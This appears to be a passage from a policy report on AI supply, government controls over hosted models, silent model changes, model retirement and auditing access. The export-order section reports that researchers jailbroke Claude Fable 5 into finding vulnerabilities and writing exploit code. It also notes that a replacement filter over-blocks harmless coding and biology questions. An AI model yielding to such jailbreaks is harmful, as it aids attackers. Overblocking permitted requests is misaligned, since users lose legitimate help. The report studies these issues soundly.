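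The public could read Hegseth's January instruction about "any lawful use" but not the draft clauses that Amodei and Michael were exchanging. Press reports at the time relied on unnamed people familiar with the talks. Both sides then argued their case publicly in February. If they had settled quietly, few people would have learned what limits they had agreed on.

Congress learned of the formal designation when Hegseth made it. The older law requires the secretary to notify the relevant committees and explain his reasons. It also lets him act only if less drastic measures are not reasonably available. His letters did not say which alternatives the department had considered, and Lin found nothing about them elsewhere in the record. Anthropic did not receive the department's supporting documents until 19 March, ten days after it sued.

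The courts did much better. Lin was a forum in Bovens's sense because she could demand the department's records, test its explanation and set aside its decision. When the government's lawyers had to defend the claim that Anthropic had a hidden way into deployed models, they largely abandoned it. But the courts were judging how the department had treated a supplier. Neither court ruled on whether the military may use AI for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons, and the people such surveillance would affect were not parties to the case.

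Anthropic's prohibitions also provided weak accountability because the company could not see whether the department obeyed them. Goodwin and Salem suggest that Congress could make the department certify that it does not use AI for the prohibited purposes. A congressional committee could then question the department about a specific statement, but it would still need access to classified records to check it.

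### Would open weights have prevented the dispute?

An open-weight model whose licence allowed military use would have let the department avoid this dispute, because there would have been no contract to renegotiate and no supplier to ask for an exception.

In other ways the military already had much of what open weights offer. Its copy of Claude could not change without the military knowing, and Anthropic could not turn that copy off remotely. But the military lacked the legal right to use the copy as it pleased. Anthropic could have granted that right by contract without releasing the weights publicly, but it refused to.

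Open weights would not have removed the D.C. Circuit's concern about future versions either, because the department would still have needed somebody to build a better model. The department might have chosen a closed model anyway, because Hegseth valued Claude's capabilities and open models were less capable than closed ones.

People who trust Anthropic more than they trust the department have the most to lose from open weights. Two civil liberties groups, the ACLU and CDT, asked to support the company in court in their *Unopposed Motion of the American Civil Liberties Union* (2026). An open-weight developer could put the same two prohibitions in its licence, but it would be no better able than Anthropic was to see whether the military obeyed them, and it would have no further deliveries to withhold. Unless Congress legislated, the only restraints left would be existing law and the department's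 own rules. Amodei's example of purchased location records suggests that existing law would permit a good deal of surveillance.

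## Case report: the June 2026 export order and selective release

The US government's ban on Claude in February 2026 applied to its own departments and contractors. In June, the government issued an order that led Anthropic to switch off its two newest models for every customer worldwide, most of whom had no part in the Pentagon dispute. Most customers could not use the models for almost three weeks.

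### Three days on sale

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with different safeguards, on 9 June. Fable 5 went on general sale with filters that block requests for help with hacking, among other things. Mythos 5 had fewer filters and went only to selected members of Project Glasswing, a programme for organisations that defend computer systems. Anthropic had at first considered Mythos too dangerous to release, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*.

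The danger comes from Mythos 5's skill at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes the model as better at this than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. The same skill could help a hospital find flaws in its own systems or help a criminal use those flaws to break in.

At 5:21 p.m. Washington time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department. It barred the company from giving any foreign national access to either model without a licence, whether the person was abroad, in the United States or on Anthropic's own staff. The order took effect immediately. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it turned both models off for everyone, including Americans.

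Customers therefore had no notice, but Anthropic may have had some warning. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) cites a Politico report that Amodei had resisted requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily.

### The security reason

The letter did not explain the government's concern in any detail, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets past a model's safeguards. Researchers at Amazon, which sells Claude through its cloud service, had got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw.

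Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 all found the same vulnerabilities, and even the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 could write the same demonstration. Anthropic concluded that the jailbreak had given the researchers nothing they could not get elsewhere. It had an interest in reaching that conclusion, but it named the models, so anyone with the Amazon report could check. More than 80 cybersecurity leaders, at firms including Nvidia and Adobe, also called the banned models only an incremental advance on their rivals and argued in an open letter that the ban made it harder to find and repair software flaws.

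S&P Global reported that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told lawmakers the order was based on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model, not on a phone call from Amazon's chief executive. He said the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation carries out such evaluations. Anthropic says that researchers there later tested Fable 5's original and improved safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

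That agreement weakens the case for the order but does not settle whether it was justified, since even a small gap might be unacceptable in a model this good at hacking. Officials may also have had evidence they did not share. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* cites anonymous sources for a possible fear that a China-linked group could reach Mythos through the jailbreak.

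### Was it an export?

The Commerce Department used an "is-informed" letter, a private notice to one company that it needs a licence. Just Security noted that the government had not published the order, its reasons or its legal basis. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two grounds in the letter. The first is a 2018 law that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second is a regulation covering exports that might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. The firm sees some factual basis for concern about such exports but no precedent for applying the rule to every foreign person worldwide.

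It is also doubtful that using a model through an API counts as an export, because the customer never receives the model. The department had told companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software was not an export if it transferred no technology or source code. Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests legislators thought it did not yet have that power. An essay in the Harvard Law Review considers whether the department could instead have relied on controlling the models' individual answers, but notes that the letter targets the models themselves.

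At least one customer, Legion LegalTech, sued over the order. The company used Fable 5 and had employees in Canada. It asked a court to cancel the order, arguing in part that it went beyond the department's legal authority. The government withdrew the order within weeks, which may leave the court with little reason to rule. If the court doesn't rule, the department's claim that it can control remote access would remain untested, and the department could use it against another model.

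### The conditions of return

On 26 June the department exempted "certain trusted partners" and their foreign staff, but only for Mythos 5. According to Bove, Anthropic restored Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. The version with fewer safeguards came back first, while Fable 5 remained unavailable to everyone. This makes sense if the government cared most about who was using the model, but it left ordinary hospitals and universities waiting for the version designed for them.

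The department lifted all the controls on 30 June, after 18 days. In a letter seen by Reuters, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, to work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and to report malicious activity. According to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026), Lutnick reserved the right to bring the controls back if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments.

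Fable 5 returned on Anthropic's own services on 1 July. Customers who got Claude through Amazon, Google or Microsoft, as many agencies do, had to wait longer.

The service had also changed. Anthropic had trained a new filter that stopped the Amazon researchers' technique in over 99% of cases but blocked harmless coding and debugging requests more often. When the filter blocks a request, the system notifies the user and sends the request to Opus 4.8. Within days, some users complained that Fable 5 was also refusing basic questions about biology. A university that had tested the model on 10 June would have needed to test it again in July.

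### Who lost what

Anthropic's other models, including Opus 4.8, worked throughout, so a benefits office using a dated snapshot of Opus 4.8 would have noticed no change. Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days, too short for most public bodies to approve it, let alone build a service around it.

An office whose software automatically adopted the newest model might have moved to Fable 5 on Tuesday and lost its summaries on Friday evening. It could have switched back to Opus 4.8 by changing the model name in its requests. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises companies to check data restrictions and validation procedures before rerouting work, so a careful office might have taken longer.

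The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban* says that British hospitals, financial firms and government researchers had integrated Fable 5 into their work and lost their tools without warning. It names no institution and describes no task that failed, and three days leaves little time for deep integration. The University of Surrey's *Frontier AI access is a growing national security question for the UK* (2026) also says that users in allied countries lost access without warning, but gives no examples. Harm to patients or research is possible but not established. Hospitals seldom announce that a software tool has stopped working, so the lack of named cases is weak evidence of no harm.

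The effects on allied governments are clearer. Britain spent the weekend after the order asking the White House to restore its access. A source close to President Trump told the Telegraph there was "zero chance" of an exemption. At the G7 summit that followed, Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, compared the shutdown to the 2008 financial crisis and warned of the "model risk" of relying on a single provider. Some European lawmakers called America's power to shut off access a "kill switch".

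A British agency had no part in the decision and no obvious place to challenge it. Its contract was with Anthropic, which was obeying the law, and the Commerce Department did not have to explain the decision to the agency.

### Britain counts the cost

The House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Science diplomacy* (2026) appeared on 7 July, six days after Fable 5 returned. The committee had begun the inquiry in April 2025 to study how research could serve British foreign policy, with a focus on health, quantum technology and space. The June order gave the committee a recent example of a wider problem.

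British governments have often treated sovereignty partly as leverage: a country can protect itself by being good at something its allies need, without owning every component. Computer Weekly's *US Anthropic restrictions dent UK tech sovereignty ambition* reports that the committee used the American restrictions to show how this approach is weak. Its chair, Chi Onwurah, told the Commons on 9 July that the ban was a "watershed moment", according to the transcript in Beyond the Vote's *Science, innovation and technology Committee* (2026). She said the committee wanted the government to define technological sovereignty, especially for AI, identify the main dependencies in its supply chains and use the results to guide investment and purchasing.

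Keir Starmer, then prime minister, had argued that publishing a list of technologies Britain needed to invest in would reveal its weaknesses to hostile states. The committee replied that China and Russia probably already knew these weaknesses, while British companies did not. Times Higher Education's *UK scientists at risk of losing AI access 'at a whim'* (2026) reports that the committee suggested ministers could share sensitive details privately with Parliament's intelligence committee.

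By August the Cabinet Office wanted to know how a longer cut-off would affect Britain. It told the business department to assess this urgently, according to Lumenova AI's *A Preview of Everyone's Problem* (2026), a software company's summary of a Financial Times report. One part would estimate what British firms lose if competitors abroad get a new model a few weeks before them. The other would examine whether foreign users of the strongest models could attack British systems before anyone had repaired them. The work was due to finish within weeks, but the government does not appear to have published a result.

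Even a good estimate of this kind would cover only part of the problem. A firm that gets a new model three weeks late loses some advantage over its competitors, but a public service that loses a model it already uses may have to stop work. The harm from losing a model depends on how many services use it and how quickly each can switch to another.

### Models for selected users

The June order took away a model that was already on sale. Companies and governments can also deny most users access to a model from the start, which causes no outage but still limits who can use the best AI.

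| Model | Who had to wait | How long |
|---|---|---|
| First Mythos model | Everyone except selected partners | About two months, from April 2026, for a version with more safeguards |
| GPT-5.6 | Everyone except about 20 partners | Just under two weeks, from 26 June |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | The British government's safety testers, among others | Until October |
| Anthropic's next frontier models | All general customers | No fixed end date, from 30 November |

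OpenAI restricted GPT-5.6 at the US government's request. The Treasury, the Commerce Department and two White House offices were worried about its hacking ability and about adversaries obtaining it, according to Information Matters' *The Digital Sovereignty Brief #3*. The government approved each of the first partners, an arrangement Altman told staff was "not our preferred long term model". OpenAI made the model generally available on 9 July, and British organisations got it on the same day as everyone else, according to Information Matters' *The Digital Sovereignty Brief #4*. American universities outside the first group had waited just as long as British ones.

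There is a good safety argument for a staged release. If a model can find thousands of unknown flaws, maintainers of important software need time to fix them before attackers can use the same model. Anthropic's filters reduce the need for a staged release, but the company says it is probably impossible to make any model fully resistant to jailbreaks. It gives the same reason for its 30-day data retention rule, so general release also reduces confidentiality.

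A small hospital or town council also has software to protect, often with fewer specialists, but is unlikely to be among the first partners. It benefits indirectly if the selected companies fix products it uses, but not if its weaknesses are in old or custom-built systems that only it runs. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, objects that treating access as a matter of national security gives most people outside Silicon Valley and a small part of Washington little say in the consequences.

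### When the testers are left out

Selective release can also exclude the people who check whether a model is safe. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, helped examine Fable 5's safeguards before launch, but Anthropic did not offer it Mythos 5.1 in September. *Britain can't ban its way to AI power* (Dacombe, 2026) describes the institute's earlier access as patronage that depended on the goodwill of American companies and, officials had begun to suspect, of the US government.

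That suspicion appears to have been right. *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) cites a Telegraph report that the White House had ordered American companies to stop sharing their latest models with British safety officials. By 11 October, after lobbying by Britain's AI minister, the White House had reversed the order and restored access to unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

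The institute lost access for only about a month, but it had no legal right to get it back. In November the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) listed the lack of statutory powers to access models among the gaps in British regulation. A British statute could require companies that sell in Britain to submit their models for testing, but they would face conflicting legal obligations if Washington forbade them to comply.

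The committee also listed controls on models that companies use internally, which raise a similar problem. Axios reported on 24 November that Anthropic and OpenAI have models far more powerful than their public ones, and that many employees think the strongest cannot be released safely. On 30 November, Amodei announced in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic would pause general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. Existing models, including Claude Fable 5.2, remain on sale.

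The pause protects the public from some misuse and takes nothing from current customers. But the longer it lasts, the further Anthropic's own tools may move ahead of those available to a university laboratory or a regulator. Staff at both companies have debated whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only, and Anthropic has said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. Outside testers would still need access to such a model, perhaps more than before, because no customers would be using it and noticing its faults.

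### The International Criminal Court's email

Public bodies had seen a related problem with ordinary software a year earlier. In February 2025 President Trump imposed sanctions on the International Criminal Court, which had issued an arrest warrant for Israel's prime minister. In May the Associated Press reported that the court's chief prosecutor, Karim Khan, had lost access to his Microsoft email account and moved to a Swiss provider.

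Microsoft denied that it had ever stopped or suspended its services to the court. It acknowledged being in contact with the court throughout the process that led to a sanctioned official's disconnection, but that wording leaves unclear who disconnected him. By Microsoft's account, only the official lost service. The court later decided to replace Microsoft's office software with openDesk, an open-source alternative from Germany.

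In both cases a decision in Washington affected a service that people used abroad, although the provider had no dispute with them. American sanctions named particular people, so a provider could identify the account concerned. The export order covered a category of people whom Anthropic could not identify, so everyone lost the service. Khan could also start using a new email address right away because email has common technical standards, whereas users who switch AI models first need to test whether the new model gives the same answers.

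### What would have kept working

Americans lost Fable 5 because Anthropic's systems could not check users' nationality. If they had been able to, a hospital in Ohio could have kept the model for its American staff, but a hospital in Leeds would still have lost it. Better identity checks would make a future order less disruptive in the United States, which might also make the government more willing to issue one.

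A second provider would have helped in June, when GPT-5.5 was still on sale. It offers less protection when one government has authority over both companies, as the limits on GPT-5.6 showed two weeks later. University of Surrey researchers recommend that Britain negotiate access guarantees with other governments instead of relying on commercial contracts. Washington refused Britain an exemption during the crisis, so Britain would have to secure any guarantee before the next one and could not be sure it would hold.

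The order would not have affected an office running an open-weight model on its own computers. It would not have affected an office using Opus 4.8 either, so holding the weights would have made little practical difference to most public bodies that month. Holding them would have mattered far more if the order had covered all of Anthropic's models. An office relying on an open-weight model would still have lacked Fable 5's best abilities, because open-weight models trail the frontier by some months, although Kimi K2.7 matched Fable 5 on the one task that had alarmed the government.

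Downloaded weights also need computers to run on. Britain hosts about 4% of the world's AI computing capacity but has sovereign control over only about 0.1%, according to the Oxford Martin School's *Oxford researchers warn Parliament that the UK cannot rely on access*. Another American order could therefore cut off access to rented computers in London as well as to a hosted model. The United States has also reportedly considered restricting its own organisations' use of Chinese open models, according to the Surrey researchers. If it persuaded allies to do the same, it would control both their main supply of AI and much of their fallback supply.

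They would prefer Britain to run frontier models locally, since it could not afford to compete with the United States and China in building them. The US military had something similar, a copy of Claude that Anthropic could not change or switch off. Anthropic would have to agree to supply such a copy to a British department, and the US government would probably have to allow it.

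## Observation: hosted models that change or disappear

Providers also routinely change and withdraw models without a lawsuit or government order forcing them to. They repair faults, tighten filters, move models to cheaper hardware and replace old versions with new ones. They announce only some of these changes. Researchers have studied the unannounced changes by testing live services from outside, and the withdrawals by checking which models published studies used.

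### Catching a silent change

In April 2025 an update made ChatGPT's GPT-4o model unusually agreeable, and OpenAI reversed it within four days. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (Ristea and Mavroudis, 2026) points out that the model's name stayed the same, so researchers who had tested it days earlier could not know whether their findings still applied. Users noticed this change because it was obvious, but a benefits office would probably not notice if its summaries began to leave out one more diagnosis in every hundred.

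Repeating the same questions is a poor way to test whether a hosted model has changed, because software picks each token partly at random and an unchanged model will often give a different answer. The probabilities behind each choice are more informative, and some APIs return their logarithms, called log probabilities, for the most likely next tokens. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) presents a test based on them.

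Every hour, the software sends a single letter, "x", and asks for one token in reply. The API returns the token and the log probabilities of the top 5 to 20 candidates. These log probabilities vary slightly even when the model has not changed, because the provider processes each request in a batch with other customers' requests and may use different chips, so the software compares averages. Suppose one candidate token has an average log probability of −1.20 on Monday (about 30%) and −1.61 on Tuesday (about 20%), a difference of 0.41. The software calculates this difference for every token it has seen and takes the mean.

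To check whether chance could explain the result, the software pools the readings from both days, then repeatedly splits them at random into two groups and calculates the difference between their means. If very few random splits produce a difference as large as the real one, something has probably changed.

Chauvin and colleagues first tried the test on 290 altered versions of five small open-weight models, where they knew what had changed. It could detect a single step of extra training. On a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.92, compared with 0.88 for a method that uses exam questions and 0.67 for one that compares longer answers. The lead over the exam questions is within the margin of error, but a year of hourly checks at GPT-4.1's prices would cost 14 cents with log probabilities and $332 with exam questions.

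They then monitored 189 endpoints at ten companies for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes. For these live services, they counted a difference only if it was far outside the endpoint's usual variation and averaged more than 1.0, meaning a typical token had become about 2.7 times more or less likely. The difference of 0.41 in the example would not have counted, so they probably missed many small changes.

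| Who ran the endpoint | Endpoints | Combined years of monitoring | Suspected changes | Changes per endpoint per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven companies serving open-weight models | 152 | 31.5 | 34 | 1.1 |
| OpenAI | 19 | 6.9 | 0 | 0 |
| xAI | 14 | 2.8 | 1 | 0.4 |
| Microsoft Azure | 4 | 1.6 | 2 | 1.3 |

Open-weight models accounted for 34 of the 37 changes, partly because they made up most of the sample. They also changed at a higher rate than the models that OpenAI and xAI hosted themselves. The published weights stay the same, but a hosting company can change how it runs them, so a benefits office that uses an open-weight model on someone else's computers may still have the model change without notice.

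The result for OpenAI is reassuring but covers few of the services that public bodies use. Only 23% of the endpoints that responded on OpenRouter returned log probabilities, and neither Anthropic nor Google was among the ten companies. The test also examines only the first token of an answer, so it could miss a setting that made summaries shorter at busy times.

Outsiders do not know what most of the 37 changes were. When Chauvin and colleagues asked about some earlier ones, the hosting companies Lambda and Nebius declined to give details, though Nebius said it makes changes regularly. xAI and another host, Fireworks, did not reply. The test cannot distinguish new weights from a new chip, and a new chip might make no practical difference to a disability claim. The test is best used as a cheap signal that an office should rerun its own test files.

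### Testing without log probabilities

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a test for the many endpoints that return only text. The researchers look for prompts on which two tokens are almost exactly tied as the most likely. They set the temperature, which controls randomness, to zero, so the software should always choose the most likely token. When two are tied, tiny variations in the computation determine which one is chosen, so both appear over repeated requests. Even a slight change to the model usually breaks the tie, and one of the tokens stops appearing.

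Hourly checks with this method would cost about $2.20 a year at GPT-4.1's prices. Log-probability tracking costs less, but the next-best method that reads only text would cost $67 a year for similar accuracy. Chauvin and colleagues searched 131 endpoints at 34 companies and found suitable prompts for 78% of them.

They monitored a smaller group of 53 endpoints once a day for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. The public changelog of Together AI, a hosting company, confirms one of them. On 29 January 2026 the company redirected requests for a Mistral model with 7 billion weights to a different Mistral model with 14 billion. Software that still requested the old model by name then received the new one's answers.

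Regular checks could help providers too. In 2025, faults in Anthropic's infrastructure made Claude's answers worse for weeks before the company detected them. At the peak, the faults affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4.

### What a dated snapshot fixes

A customer can avoid some of these surprises by asking for a dated snapshot, but the snapshot's name does not identify everything that produces an answer. OpenAI's older API returns a code called a system fingerprint, which identifies the configuration that handled a request. Ristea and Mavroudis collected 69,600 of these codes between March and May 2026 by sending the same prompt to six OpenAI model names, four of them dated snapshots. The steadiest snapshot returned 37 different codes, the most common of which appeared in only 18.8% of responses. A GPT-4.1 snapshot returned 163 different codes.

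An auditor therefore cannot use the codes to confirm that they have reached the same system as before. The codes can also reflect hardware and software, so they do not show that OpenAI changed the weights. The log-probability test had found no change in 2025 on any OpenAI endpoint, including one of the same snapshots. Both results make sense if OpenAI runs each snapshot on many slightly different configurations that give nearly the same answers. OpenAI has marked the code as deprecated and left it out of its newer API, so customers are losing this limited information.

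Repeating a real task is the most direct way to learn whether a change matters. In *Probing Materials Knowledge in LLMs*, Venugopal, Mahjoubi and Olivetti (2026) gave OpenAI's models the same materials-science problem over 18 months. The task was to predict a compound's band gap, a property that affects how well it conducts electricity, from its chemical formula. GPT-4's error varied by up to 9% from its average, which could be ordinary randomness, while GPT-4o's varied by up to 43%.

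Venugopal and colleagues attribute the larger figure to an endpoint change on 20 November 2024, which they call undocumented. OpenAI has a GPT-4o snapshot with that date. A laboratory already requesting an earlier snapshot by name might have avoided the jump.

### Proving that a provider has substituted a model

A hosting company that charges for a large model could save money by running a smaller one, or by quantizing the large one (storing its weights at lower precision so that they need less memory). Monitoring for changes would not reveal either practice if the company had done it from the start.

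*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) tested in the laboratory whether customers could detect that a provider had substituted a different model. Classifiers trained to distinguish a model's answers from those of its quantized version were right about half the time, no better than chance. Asking a model to identify itself revealed its family at best, and a system prompt could make it name another company's model. Exam scores hardly differed either, with Llama 3 70B scoring 78.2% on a test of general knowledge and its quantized version scoring 77.8%.

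A statistical comparison of many answers worked better for large models, but it failed when only a fifth of the answers came from the quantized version. A dishonest company could also recognise well-known test questions and send only those to the genuine model. These experiments show how a provider could cheat undetected, but they are not evidence that any particular company does. The similar exam scores suggest that quantizing often does little harm, though Cai and colleagues warn that it could affect safety or introduce biases that the exams do not measure.

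Log probabilities give stronger evidence if the auditor has a genuine copy of the model to compare with, but even genuine copies of the same model can give different outputs. Cai and colleagues sent 100 prompts to several API services and to their own copies of two models, with the software always choosing the most likely token, and the answers never matched exactly.

The test in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) allows for this variation. The auditor collects one answer from the service to each of a set of ordinary prompts, and generates many answers to the same prompts on a genuine copy of the model. The software scores every answer by how predictable its words are to the genuine copy, then ranks the service's answer to each prompt against the copy's answers. If the service runs the same model, its answers should be spread evenly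 across the ranking. A cluster at one end points to a different model. The prompts look like normal traffic, so a dishonest company would struggle to identify them. The test also performed better than earlier ones when the company used a substitute model for only some answers.

This test requires the model's weights, so customers of closed models would have to rely on hardware instead. Some recent chips have a sealed area, called a trusted execution environment, that can produce a signed statement of which software and weights it has loaded. In Cai and colleagues' trial with a small model, using this environment reduced tokens processed per second by less than 3% when the chip was handling 64 requests at once. The provider has to agree to install the system, and the customer has to trust the chip's manufacturer.

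Such statements would also help regulators. In late December 2025, reports emerged that xAI's Grok could generate sexualised images of minors, and authorities in Europe and the United States took action. According to Ristea and Mavroudis, it is still unclear which version of Grok produced the images and which version xAI replaced it with. The authorities could question the company and impose consequences, as Bovens's definition of accountability requires, but they could not confirm which system they were judging.

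### Research that relies on retired models

Retirement is easier to study than silent change because providers publish the dates. In *Critical Model Lifecycle Dependency for Scientific Progress*, Dong, Locatelli and colleagues (2026) compared those dates with the models named in 74,029 computational linguistics papers published since 2018. They used Gemma 4, an open-weight model, to extract the names from each paper's full text. A manual check of 100 papers found that 94.6% of the extracted names were correct, and a second open-weight model gave the same results as Gemma 4 96.7% of the time.

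Since 2023, 47.8% of the papers have used at least one closed model from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic. Of these, 95% used OpenAI's models. Much of what the field has learned about language models may therefore be specific to one company's products, including their filters and tokenization.

By June 2026, providers had deprecated (marked for withdrawal) at least one model version used in 71.6% of the closed-model papers, and had shut down at least one in 34.3%. Many papers tested several models, so a shutdown did not always remove all of a paper's evidence. Providers had shut down every closed model used in 1,348 papers, or about one in fifteen.

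Only 14% of the mentions of closed models specified an exact snapshot. For a paper that specified only "GPT-4", Dong and colleagues used the retirement date of the whole GPT-4 family, which could be wrong for a particular version. They left out nearly a third of the mentions because they could not date them, so the true totals are probably higher. The audit also did not record what each model was used for, which matters because losing the model that a paper set out to study is worse than losing one that only helped to label data.

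Medical research shows a similar pattern. *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications* (Wolfrath, Conroy and colleagues, 2026) searched the abstracts of biomedical papers published from 2022 to early 2026 and found 8,931 mentions of the 50 most-used models in 5,242 papers. Commercial closed models made up 77.7% of the mentions. In about 42% of mentions, the model had been retired before the paper came out or was due to be retired within two years.

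At least three-quarters of that 42% depended on retirements that had not yet happened when Wolfrath and colleagues did their count. OpenAI had scheduled GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo, which account for more than half of it, to retire on 23 October 2026, and providers sometimes move such dates. Only 256 mentions, or 2.9%, were of models retired before the paper was published, but this figure is more certain because those retirements had already happened. Claude 3.5 Sonnet retired in October 2025, and a third of the 172 papers that cite it appeared afterwards, which suggests that peer review can take up much of the time a model is available.

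Wolfrath and colleagues examined only abstracts, so they missed versions named elsewhere in the papers. They used GPT-4o to extract the names, which shows how hard closed models are to avoid, but they reported the exact snapshot.

### Failed reruns and false conclusions

Florian Angermeir and colleagues examined 85 software engineering studies that relied on OpenAI's models. Dong and colleagues report that Angermeir's team could not fully reproduce any of the studies, and they list deprecated models and dependence on particular versions among the reasons.

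A study also fails such a test if it has no working published code, so the result does not mean that 85 experiments gave a different answer the second time. *Large Language Models for Software Engineering* (Siddiq, Islam-Gomes and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 640 papers in the same field and found persistent gaps in code, documentation and version records. Some conferences award badges to papers that share their materials, but the badges often showed only that files existed, not that anyone could run them. Better access to old models would not fix these problems.

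Retiring a model does not make earlier findings about it false. Suppose a 2024 paper reported that GPT-4 found 90% of the diagnoses in a set of medical letters. Once OpenAI retires that version, outsiders cannot repeat the measurement, but it may still be accurate. If the research team kept the model's answers, others can check how the team scored them. Researchers can also use current models to test a wider conclusion, for example that language models tend to miss diagnoses near the end of a long file. Agreement across several models would be better evidence for that conclusion than an exact rerun on GPT-4.

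A hospital that bought software because of the 90% figure would still have to test the replacement model on its own letters.

Silent changes also make failed replications harder to interpret. Ristea and Mavroudis note that if a second team gets a different result from the same endpoint, the first team may have been wrong, the teams may have used different methods, or the provider may have changed the system. With a fixed copy of the model, the teams could rule out the last explanation.

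### How open a model must be for research

Michaelov and colleagues argue that the necessary degree of openness depends on what a researcher wants to show. Their main judgements are as follows.

| Aim | Closed model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Show that some AI system can do a task | Enough | Enough |
| Produce an answer that others can check, such as a proof | Enough | Enough |
| Measure how a model performs | Only if the provider solves the problem of changing versions | Enough |
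| Compare two models | Only if researchers can also separate each model from the software around it | Enough |
| Explain behaviour from a model's internal workings | Not enough | Sometimes enough; may also need training data or code |

The row on comparing models is there because a closed service may include web search, a calculator, filters and hidden instructions. If one service beats another at arithmetic, the reason might be a calculator. Many closed services also withhold the model's probabilities, which researchers usually use to estimate how confident the model is in an answer. A doctor who gets a suggested diagnosis would want that estimate. The doctor can ask for a percentage, but the number the model writes may not match the probabilities it computed.

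One objection is that only closed models may be good enough for some research. Michaelov and colleagues reply that claims about a closed model's superior performance often rest on the unreliable comparisons they criticise, so researchers should not choose one on reported performance alone. This reply goes too far if it means ignoring a large and repeated advantage, but researchers should still test whether open models can do a given job.

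Researchers may also lack the computers to run an open-weight model. They can rent access from a hosting company, as Michaelov and colleagues suggest, but 34 of the 37 suspected changes found by monitoring affected open-weight models on such services. This contradicts Michaelov and colleagues' claim that renting solves the problem of changing versions. Renting is still useful, because a researcher who doubts the host can compare its answers with those of a genuine copy. Publicly funded services in the United States and Europe also let researchers examine the internal workings of widely used open-weight models for free, and some universities host models themselves.

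Dong and colleagues defend research on closed frontier models, arguing that a study of a newly released system has to use that system, whatever its provider plans to do with it later. They think the harm comes when other researchers build on a result after the model is gone. Michaelov and colleagues partly agree, because they consider closed products a proper subject for research on how AI affects people and on harms that current products can cause.

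The two papers disagree more sharply about peer review. Michaelov and colleagues would let reviewers reject a paper that does not justify its use of a closed model or limit its conclusions to match. Dong and colleagues want authors to report the details but do not want reviewers to reject papers because of them, partly because stricter demands could penalise researchers with little money. Requiring authors to limit their conclusions seems fair to both concerns because it costs nothing, but requiring them to repeat an experiment on expensive hardware would be unfair to those who cannot afford it.

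### Versions, archives and preservation

The easiest improvement is to name the exact model snapshot, which Wolfrath and colleagues compare to reporting a drug's lot number in a clinical study. Dong and colleagues also recommend naming the platform, because a model's default settings, and sometimes the model itself, can differ between the provider's own API, a cloud company and a reseller. They also ask researchers to give the model's scheduled retirement date and say what will remain afterwards. Researchers could publish the model's answers, repeat the experiment on a named open-weight model or state that exact replication will be impossible.

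If a benefits office kept similar records for each summary, an auditor could count how many summaries left out a letter, even after the provider had retired the model.

Wolfrath and colleagues recommend that researchers whose work has long-term uses, such as support for clinical guidelines, rely on open-weight models and store a copy of the weights in a permanent repository alongside the paper. Michaelov and colleagues add that the licence must allow the copy to be shared, and that researchers should record their hardware and software. None of this is possible with a closed model unless its provider cooperates.

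Providers retire models partly because keeping more of them available costs more. In 2025, Anthropic promised to preserve the weights of its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. Anthropic could therefore bring back an old model for a court or a research team, but the promise does not oblige it to, and outsiders cannot run the stored weights themselves. Michaelov and colleagues say that a closed provider could largely solve the problem of changing versions by letting users choose an exact version, keeping old versions available for a reasonable period and giving trustworthy assurances that it has done both. They know of no provider that does all three.

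## Tests of outside scrutiny with and without the weights

Even if a provider keeps old versions of a model available, an outside examiner's access limits what they can learn about those versions. Access can range from sending prompts to holding the weights, and it may include the developer's own documents.

### What an examiner can see

Suppose an auditor suspects that the benefits office's summaries leave out more evidence when the claimant is a woman.

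| Access | A question the auditor could answer | A question the auditor could not answer |
|---|---|---|
| Queries only | Do summaries omit more diagnoses when "Mr" becomes "Ms" in otherwise identical files? | Does the same happen in kinds of file the auditor did not think to test? |
| Output probabilities | Is the model less certain about a woman's diagnosis even when it lists it? | Which part of the model's computation causes the difference? |
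| Fine-tuning | Does a bias return after a little extra training on the office's old decisions? | Which of the developer's choices put the bias there? |
| Full weights | If the auditor alters the model's internal record of the claimant's sex, does the summary change? | Do caseworkers notice the omissions and correct them? |
| Documents on training and deployment | Did the developer train mostly on letters about men, and did it check for the effect? | How large is the bias in the tool as it runs today? |

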